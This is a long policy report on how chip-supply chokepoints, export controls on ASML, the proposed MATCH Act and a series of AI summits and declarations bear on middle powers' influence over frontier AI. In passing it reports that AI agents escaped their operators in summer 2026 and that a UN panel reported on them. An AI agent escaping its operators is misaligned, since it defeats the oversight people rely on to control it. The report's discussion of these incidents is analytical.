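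Printing smaller circuits requires light with a shorter wavelength. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and can make chips down to the so-called 7-nanometre generation. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and make more advanced chips. ASML makes every EUV machine in the world and competes only with Japan's Nikon in DUV immersion, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute.

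| Input | Main suppliers | Approximate share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | A decade or more |
| Photoresist for EUV | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu (Japan) | 90% | A few years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | 80% | Two to four years |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | Five years or more |

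The Asian shares are for 2025 or slightly earlier. The replacement times are rough estimates from comparable projects, since nobody has had to replace any of these suppliers completely. ASML teamed up with an American EUV research consortium in 1999, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology about twenty years later. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, with an older process than it used in Taiwan. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to catch up with TSMC, is aiming for mass production in 2027 with technology from IBM, according to Asia Times. Replacing the memory suppliers would be quicker, because the American company Micron already makes memory and would mainly need more factories.

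A country that uses a chokepoint gives its customers a reason to depend on it less. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean chipmakers found other sources for some of the chemicals, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

Even ASML's monopoly may matter less than it seems. ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* describes EUV as the only scalable way to mass-produce chips for modern AI. But Clingendael, a Dutch think tank, mentions claims that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has already made 5-nanometre circuits without the latest Western machines. Making such chips with DUV, the older technology, costs more because it takes more steps and wastes more wafers, but that does not rule it out for a government willing to pay.

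### What The Hague gave up and what it got

The Netherlands approved the export of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the licence lapse the following year. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had lobbied the Dutch government for months to stop the sale. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. In 2022 the American government began to press for limits on the older DUV machines too.

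| Date | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Controls on 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | United States, Netherlands, Japan | An unpublished deal to limit exports to China |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Licences required for the most advanced DUV immersion machines |
| October 2023 | United States | American licences required for some older ASML machines |
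| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licences required for the same older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls on ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

The terms of the 2023 deal are hard to reconstruct. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* warned that the Dutch might never publish some of the changes. For example, a licensing office can start refusing applications it used to consider case by case, without changing any published rule.

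In return, the United States restricted its own toolmakers first, at particular cost to Lam Research. This addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge, publicly called the American controls "a down payment".

ASML also got time to sell, because new Dutch licences let it keep shipping to China after the 2023 rules took effect. China's share of its sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. The Americans noticed and objected, and the Dutch government revoked licences for two of the most advanced DUV models in January 2024. In September 2024, the Netherlands regained the right to license the older machines itself by copying the American rule.

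Dylan, who interviewed former officials from both governments, considers these gains smaller than they look. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chip production. The two sides had also agreed the timetable in advance, so the Dutch did not win the delay before their rules by holding out. Several Americans regretted not moving faster.

### The MATCH Act

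The dispute has since shifted to machines that Chinese factories already own. In April 2026 American lawmakers from both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce what Chinese factories can make with the machines they have.

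The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Stanciuc cites an exposure of nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, while IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) gives about a fifth without specifying the period. JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent in early December because of the bill, according to Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026).

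The Dutch government first tried to show that it was reliable, hoping to persuade Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. On 23 June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, and lobbied against the bill on the same trip (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The bill nevertheless continued to gain support, which spying allegations involving Nvidia and reports of smuggled AI chips increased further in November.

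By December the Dutch were openly opposing the bill. Their parliament wrote to Congress, warning that it could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). Sjoerdsma arranged two more days of talks in Washington and was working with Germany, France and the European Commission. According to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*), he told the Dutch parliament that if the bill passed, he would ask the American government not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

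Sponsors had tied the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress wanted to pass before the end of the year. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought it too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027. An amendment dropping the automatic American controls, the part the Dutch object to most, would be better evidence that Dutch pressure had worked than a delay would be, because Gallego had his own objections and expects support for restricting China to continue. Congress also has a milder option, the STRIDE Act, which would require the State Department to coordinate chip controls with allies, according to Just Security.

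### Whose policy the Netherlands carried out

American export law can apply to a Dutch machine because some of the machine's technology is American. The light source in an EUV machine comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy and has a large research centre in Connecticut. American export rules normally cover a foreign product only if American content exceeds a set share of its value. The October 2023 rule reduced that share to zero for certain lithography machines, so a single American part was enough. Another rule, the foreign direct product rule, can cover goods made abroad with American technology or software.

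The second rule was available from the start, and one American official called it a "pistol on the table". Former American officials told Dylan that they held back from using it mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because they feared that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. One said that the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

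These interviews are limited evidence because the officials were recalling events from several years earlier, and Americans may prefer to remember restraint as generosity. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* takes the opposite view, that the United States does not control the most important lever in the chip contest and depends on Dutch cooperation. The Dutch and Japanese also kept some freedom. War on the Rocks points out that they never matched some American controls, such as the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

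On balance, the Netherlands carried out an American policy and negotiated the timing and some of the details. The Dutch controls probably left Chinese developers with fewer good chips, which is a large effect on frontier AI. But the United States wanted that effect and had the legal means to pursue it without Dutch consent, so the result is weak evidence of Dutch influence.

That policy also used up Dutch leverage over China. Tom's Hardware's *EU considers DUV export ban* reports that Chinese factories rely heavily on ASML's DUV machines and have no credible substitute. The Hague could in principle have offered Beijing continued sales in exchange for concessions, but it can't threaten to withhold machines it has already blocked at American request. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says restrictions also push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster.

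### Why China's chokepoint worked

China had bargaining power over the United States that the Dutch lacked. In 2025 China sharply cut exports of critical minerals to most countries. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), from the EU's security think tank EUISS, concludes that this forced the United States to bargain over controls it had called non-negotiable.

Dylan sets three conditions for a chokepoint to give a middle power real leverage. The leading power must be unable to replace the input easily, cutting off the supply must hurt the leading power more than the holder, and the holder must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough. China met all three with minerals, but the first is the only one the Netherlands clearly meets.

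Taiwan might meet the second condition, since losing TSMC's output would stop most production of advanced AI chips. But Taiwan relies on American support against a Chinese attack, so it could hardly survive a serious quarrel with Washington. Japan and South Korea also rely on American military protection, and the United States could fall back on Micron for memory chips. China can also hurt countries that hold chokepoints. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025, China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips and European carmakers ran short. The Dutch government suspended the order giving it control within weeks.

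### Trading supply for access to models

Despite this record, many analysts advise middle powers to acquire chokepoints. Winter-Levy recommends them as a hedge in almost every scenario and considers them most valuable in those where AI most threatens a country's economic and political standing. He cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a successful bet made long before anyone knew how much it would matter.

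Leicht suggests in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* that such countries make a strategic contribution that gives an allied great power a reason to share its models and computing power. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends that governments choose a few areas for leverage and accept dependence in others.

This use of a chokepoint needs no explicit threat. If American officials know that cutting off Dutch hospitals would make the next negotiation over ASML harder, they may decide against it. Brookings thinks mutual dependence should work this way, but says governments should not treat their supplies as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

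Pax Silica would be an obvious place to negotiate such an exchange, but it may also limit what members can do together. Brookings cites an August Reuters report on a draft State Department letter that tells recipients not to join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter was aimed mainly at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording is broad enough to cover a separate club of chip suppliers. It is unclear whether the department ever sent it. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* warns that members may only be replacing dependence on China with more American oversight.

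### Using chips to demand safety

Other proposals would use the supply chain to limit dangerous AI development. They differ most in whether the United States would have to agree.

- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) wants the countries that already control chip exports, led by the United States, to withhold advanced chips from any country that lets developers avoid safety rules.
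- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other states with "specific leverage over AI development" could join its governing council later.
- *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, would have middle powers begin without either superpower.

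Under the third plan, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research outside an agreed inspection system, members would respond together, moving from stricter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, as if the research were an armed attack.

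The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The EU and India together would meet both thresholds, though they would only narrowly meet the one for output. That membership would include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but not Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, because the thresholds are based on size rather than control of the chip supply. The designers expect membership to become more attractive as the group grows, until each superpower would rather join than face isolation.

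### The cost of carrying out the threat

Leicht calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take to influence the superpowers, but thinks governments could not accept it. He describes using chip leverage as "economically suicidal".

Suppose the world's chipmakers have 300 EUV machines and expect to add 70 in the coming year, about ASML's current annual output. If the Netherlands stopped all deliveries for that year, they would have 300 machines instead of 370, or 19 percent fewer than planned. The existing machines would keep running, and so would every chip already in a data centre. At roughly €200 million a machine, ASML would lose about €14 billion in sales, and its Dutch and other European suppliers would suffer too. Refusing to service the existing machines would hurt chipmakers faster, but it would also damage ASML's reputation more and invite a harsher response.

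Brookings expects the American government to consider responding with licence conditions on AI processors, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors, and pressure through security relationships. It could also stop deliveries from San Diego of the light sources ASML needs to build EUV machines. The June order showed that it can also withdraw access to AI models within hours.

A coalition is meant to spread these costs, but it gives each member a reason to leave. Suppose three countries withhold supplies and American retaliation costs each of them $10 billion. The United States then offers $5 billion in trade benefits to the first that resumes exports. That country would be $15 billion better off than if it stayed, and the other two would face the pressure alone. Leicht objects that the plan combines large rewards for defection with no way to back down. Its supporters suggest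 heavy penalties for leaving, and argue that governments would stay if they believed that a superpower's superintelligence would end their independence. Few governments appear to believe this yet.

Defection does less damage when a buyer needs every supplier's product. A new EUV chip factory needs both ASML's machines and Japanese photoresist, so it could not open if Japan defected but the Netherlands held out. Where suppliers compete, as they do in memory chips, one defector could replace much of what the others withheld. Keeping the few members without substitutes therefore matters more to a coalition than its total size, but the United States would put those members under the most pressure.

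Timing may be the hardest problem. The plan's designers concede that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close. Withholding machines reduces the supply of chips only gradually, and the United States already has most of the world's computing power. The threat would therefore work best years before the danger was obvious, when governments would be least willing to accept the losses it would cause them. Leicht adds that governments might still resort to it if AI badly damaged their economies, because they would then have less to lose.

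### Whether anyone has used a chokepoint on frontier models

By early December 2026, no holder of a chip chokepoint was publicly known to have used it to change a rule on how developers train, test or release frontier models. The Dutch negotiations and the main American concessions concerned exports to China, and China's success with minerals concerned trade and chip controls. Research on using chokepoints to influence rules for frontier developers is at an early stage. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in grants for work on middle powers, including how they could build leverage and use it to make AI safer.

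The June cut-off was the best opportunity so far. Eleven days after the order, while Fable was still switched off, Sjoerdsma was in Washington to sign Pax Silica. The stated purpose was to protect ASML's sales.

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would tighten limits on servicing chipmaking machines in China. The Dutch government could offer some of those limits in return for guaranteed notice before any future cut-off of AI models, which would be another chance to seek something less ambitious than a safety treaty. It would have to make the deal before the bill passed, because afterwards the American government could impose the limits without offering anything.

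## Summits, treaties and coalitions of middle powers

Chip suppliers could withhold chips, but none is known to have asked for safer AI models in return for supplying them. Diplomats have often asked for safer models, but without any such leverage. Since 2023 governments have held four large AI summits, opened a treaty for signature and created two UN bodies, mostly at the urging of middle powers. The clearest result is that several companies published safety plans before a deadline agreed in Seoul, but no international agreement limits what a frontier developer may build.

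### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Hosts | Main result | Leading states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI by 28 countries and the EU | Both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Safety commitments by 16 companies, and a ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU | The US signed the statement, China did not |
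| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI with about 60 signatories | China signed, the US did not |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Declaration on spreading the benefits of AI by more than 80 countries | Both signed |

At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, and some of them agreed with developers that public institutes should help test new models. The American government announced its own testing institute the same week. But the government had been preparing an executive order on AI for months, so the British summit may have affected only the timing.

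In Seoul, ministers promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contained none. Such a threshold would mark the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards.

By then the focus had shifted from safety to investment. Macron called his meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment in France. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned Europe against heavy regulation. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain complained that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and neglected national security.

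India then became the first country in the Global South to host the summit, which drew 250,000 participants, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank. Companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Testing in more languages also matters for safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil. Both leading states signed the declaration, which imposed no duties. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, nevertheless said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

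This shift is due partly to changes of government, especially in Washington, and partly to the hosts' interests, since a country that builds no frontier models has good reason to ask first how it will benefit from them. The two summit declarations that both leading states signed did not require either to do anything specific.

### What became of the Seoul promises

The companies at Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, nine months later. Each framework would explain how the company assesses severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. Each company set its own thresholds, and breaking the promise carried no penalty.

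The testing organisation METR counted 12 published frameworks at the end of 2025.

| First published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| After it, by the end of 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Not in METR's count | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

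The three leading developers already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, although Google DeepMind had published its first only four days earlier and may have timed it for the summit. The summit's effect on other companies is easier to see. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon linked their frameworks to the Seoul commitments.

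The timing and the companies' own explanations both point to the summit. By this report's standard, South Korea and Britain therefore influenced developers' conduct, though they share the credit with the American government, which supported the commitments and had obtained similar promises from many of the same companies in 2023.

Companies mostly changed what they published. xAI met the deadline with a draft and finished its framework six months later. None of the three Chinese signatories appears in METR's count, although Zhipu and MiniMax make some of the best-known open-weight models. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published detailed safety information. Google said it was keeping those promises.

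The promise to stop has weakened most. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Both decisions reflect the same problem. A company that stops alone loses customers to competitors that continue.

The promise to publish has become stronger, because California's SB 53 has made it a legal duty for large frontier developers.

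### A code, a treaty, two UN bodies and a network

Four other international efforts cover some of the same ground. The only binding one has little to do with frontier models.

| | Who takes part | Legal force | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process | The G7, more than 50 supporting countries, and companies that choose to report | None | Code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
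| Council of Europe convention | Mainly European states, with some from other regions | Binds states that ratify it | Protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, all UN members in the dialogue | None | Assesses evidence and brings governments together |
| International testing network | Ten founding members, including the US, the EU, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya | None | Develops and compares test methods |

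Japan started the Hiroshima Process during its G7 presidency in 2023. Since February 2025 companies have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they assess risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 20 or so organisations to reply. Outsiders can compare the companies' answers, but nobody checks whether they are true.

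The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty exempts national security, and each country can choose whether to apply the rules directly to private companies or protect people from those companies in some other way. It does not require frontier models to pass any test. China did not take part. The United States signed under President Biden but is not bound unless it ratifies the treaty, which seems very unlikely under President Trump.

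Many other countries also had no say in the text. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the organisation joined the negotiations. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income members of the OECD. None were from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final. Countries that did not take part, such as Kenya and India, can still join.

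Small and middle powers are included in the two UN bodies on AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, after all 193 members had endorsed closer cooperation on AI the year before (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). One is an expert panel, whose members the Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, over American opposition. The vote showed that the United States can't block a UN expert panel, though the panel can't compel it to act. The panel's September report on escaped AI agents gives governments an assessment that neither a developer nor a leading state wrote.

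The testing network has the most practical task. In its first joint exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. If one institute gives a model three attempts at a task and another gives it ten, the second will probably report a more capable model. Governments need to settle such details before they can agree on a threshold. In late 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

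In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without permission. Governments have not agreed on any red lines, with less than four weeks left before the deadline.

### What governments decided in autumn 2026

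The escapes of AI agents that summer made diplomacy more urgent. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries joined von der Leyen in signing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. Norway and Finland head the list of signatories, which also includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the UAE. They want independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also suggest that UN members "explore creating an international institution" to set standards and verify compliance.

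The signatories ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" but do not promise to legislate. South Africa, for example, withdrew its own draft AI policy in April. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). That day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

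France held its own meeting on 9 November. It produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which the Dutch government lists as signed by nine countries and nine companies. The countries include Britain, Japan and Canada, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Developers promised to:

- disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks
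- support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"
- build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use

The last promise also covers testing before release, to which the EU's AI Act may not apply. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of them. They agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help.

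The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA said it was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ministers had promised in Seoul two and a half years earlier to work on such limits.

### Canada's board and the Montréal summit

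Canada has proposed the most specific new institution. In September Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the body would evaluate AI models before release and that he had discussed it with G7 and G20 countries, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

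The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. The board has no legal power over banks and does not inspect them. Members agree on a standard, each puts it into its own law, and the others review whether it has done so. The board also publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

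An AI board could work the same way. Its members might agree on a test for whether a model can attack a power grid, and each would require developers to pass it before selling in its market. But Solomon described a body that evaluates models itself, which would need expert testers and early access to the models. Britain's institute lost that access in September at the White House's request. A board without the United States would risk losing it too, unless its members required testing by law as a condition of sale.

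The board did not exist by early December. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that something still needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). In September he had avoided saying that Canada was leading the effort. Uuk reports that the campaign groups that wrote to EU leaders in November about enforcing the AI Act also asked them to back the board.

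The Canada-EU summit in Montréal on 30 October might have been an occasion to found a coalition of middle powers. Before the summit, foreign-policy experts in Canada urged the two sides to draw up a "Middle Power Charter". Don Tapscott, a Canadian writer on technology, wanted to add an alliance whose members would share computing power, open models and technical standards. In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, Tapscott (2026) also wanted middle powers to license and inspect the most powerful systems, though he conceded that these countries "obviously cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop".

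The leaders instead launched an "Alliance for the Future", a broad partnership on trade, defence, energy and technology. In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) promised to work together on the infrastructure behind AI, including cloud services, computing power, data and models. This work may make both less dependent on American suppliers. The partnership is closer to Tapscott's alliance than to his inspection scheme. Solomon's remarks five weeks later confirm that the summit had not produced a working safety board.

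### The EU's push for a global pact

EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for their first in-depth discussion of AI. They spent much of it on investment and agreed to return to governance in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Commission is raising the idea of a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. It hopes the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make an agreement easier. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time.

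Under the American constitution, the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, so a new majority in Congress cannot make a treaty against Trump's wishes. Congress could pass a domestic law that matched European rules, but Trump could veto it. A more realistic aim before the next presidential election is to persuade members of Congress to use European definitions and reporting rules in American bills.

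Decisions could still come from the G20 or the UN. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Neither effort has a text that the United States and China have agreed to discuss.

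### The case that leading states and companies decide

The columnist Gideon Rachman doubts that middle powers can build much of a counterweight. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He wrote after Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November without agreeing on anything significant. The meeting illustrates the middle powers' exclusion, but the lack of agreement also means that the great powers have not produced an alternative.

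The record since 2023 largely supports the claim that leading states ignore what they dislike. The United States did not sign the 2025 Paris statement or the 2026 declaration, and China has signed only broad texts. Neither country has faced visible consequences for refusing.

In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Lindsay Newman of Chatham House (2026) argues that governments are no longer the main actors, because private firms are writing the rules of the AI era, and that middle powers have arrived late. She points out that Nvidia's market value is between the yearly output of Japan and that of Germany. This comparison exaggerates Nvidia's power, because a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect in future, while a country's output is what it produces in one year. She also gives the example of Anthropic, which the American government labelled a supply chain risk, but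 this shows a state punishing a company. In June the same government switched off Anthropic's best models with a letter.

Her argument is stronger when applied to middle powers alone. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, ten American technology lobby groups have filed 260 complaints with US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Companies can therefore use the American government against smaller countries' governments. They may also write their own rules. In September the leading laboratories were privately discussing creating their own safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New Safety Body* (2026).

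That same month, however, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for regulation, according to an Associated Press article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). They may have wanted to share the blame for future accidents or to bind their competitors. Governments can use either motive, since a company that fears being the only one to slow down needs somebody to make the others slow down too.

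### Shared practice without a treaty

Supporters of diplomacy reply that a rule can take hold without a treaty. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes, who calls this "convergence through practice". In this account, companies first make voluntary promises. Governments and testers then develop common ways to check them, and customers come to expect the results, until refusing harms a company nearly as much as breaking a law would.

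Incident reporting could develop this way. OpenAI already has to report serious incidents to the EU and to California. If Japan, Canada and Britain accepted the same form with the same definitions, OpenAI would save work by using it everywhere. Insurers and hospitals could then ask every supplier for its reports, including Google, which did not sign the declaration in Paris. If Google refused, it might lose contracts to companies that agreed. In October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, so the practice already has support in a leading state. The summer's escapes are enough to explain that decision, even if middle powers had no influence on it.

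Safety frameworks have already gone through most of these stages. Anthropic and OpenAI invented the practice, governments at the Seoul summit helped spread it, and California and the EU now require it. This partly confirms Newman's view of who writes the rules. It also suggests that middle powers can contribute by making companies adopt the practices of their more careful competitors.

The approach works best for duties that take little effort, such as filling in a form or publishing a test result. A promise to withhold a profitable model requires developers to give up revenue, and their retreat from that part of the Seoul commitments suggests that expectation alone will not make them keep it. Chatham House researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues think serious coordination will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where governments can build on existing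 institutions. The attacks of 2026 crossed borders and led to a declaration within months, but not to a new institution, perhaps because they did little lasting damage.

The next practical trial will be the standard format for test results that the signatories promised in Paris. Institutes in the testing network already know how to compare methods, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have agreed in principle to publish. However, the November 2026 declaration sets no deadline. At Seoul, companies had to deliver by the next summit, and several did so in its final days.
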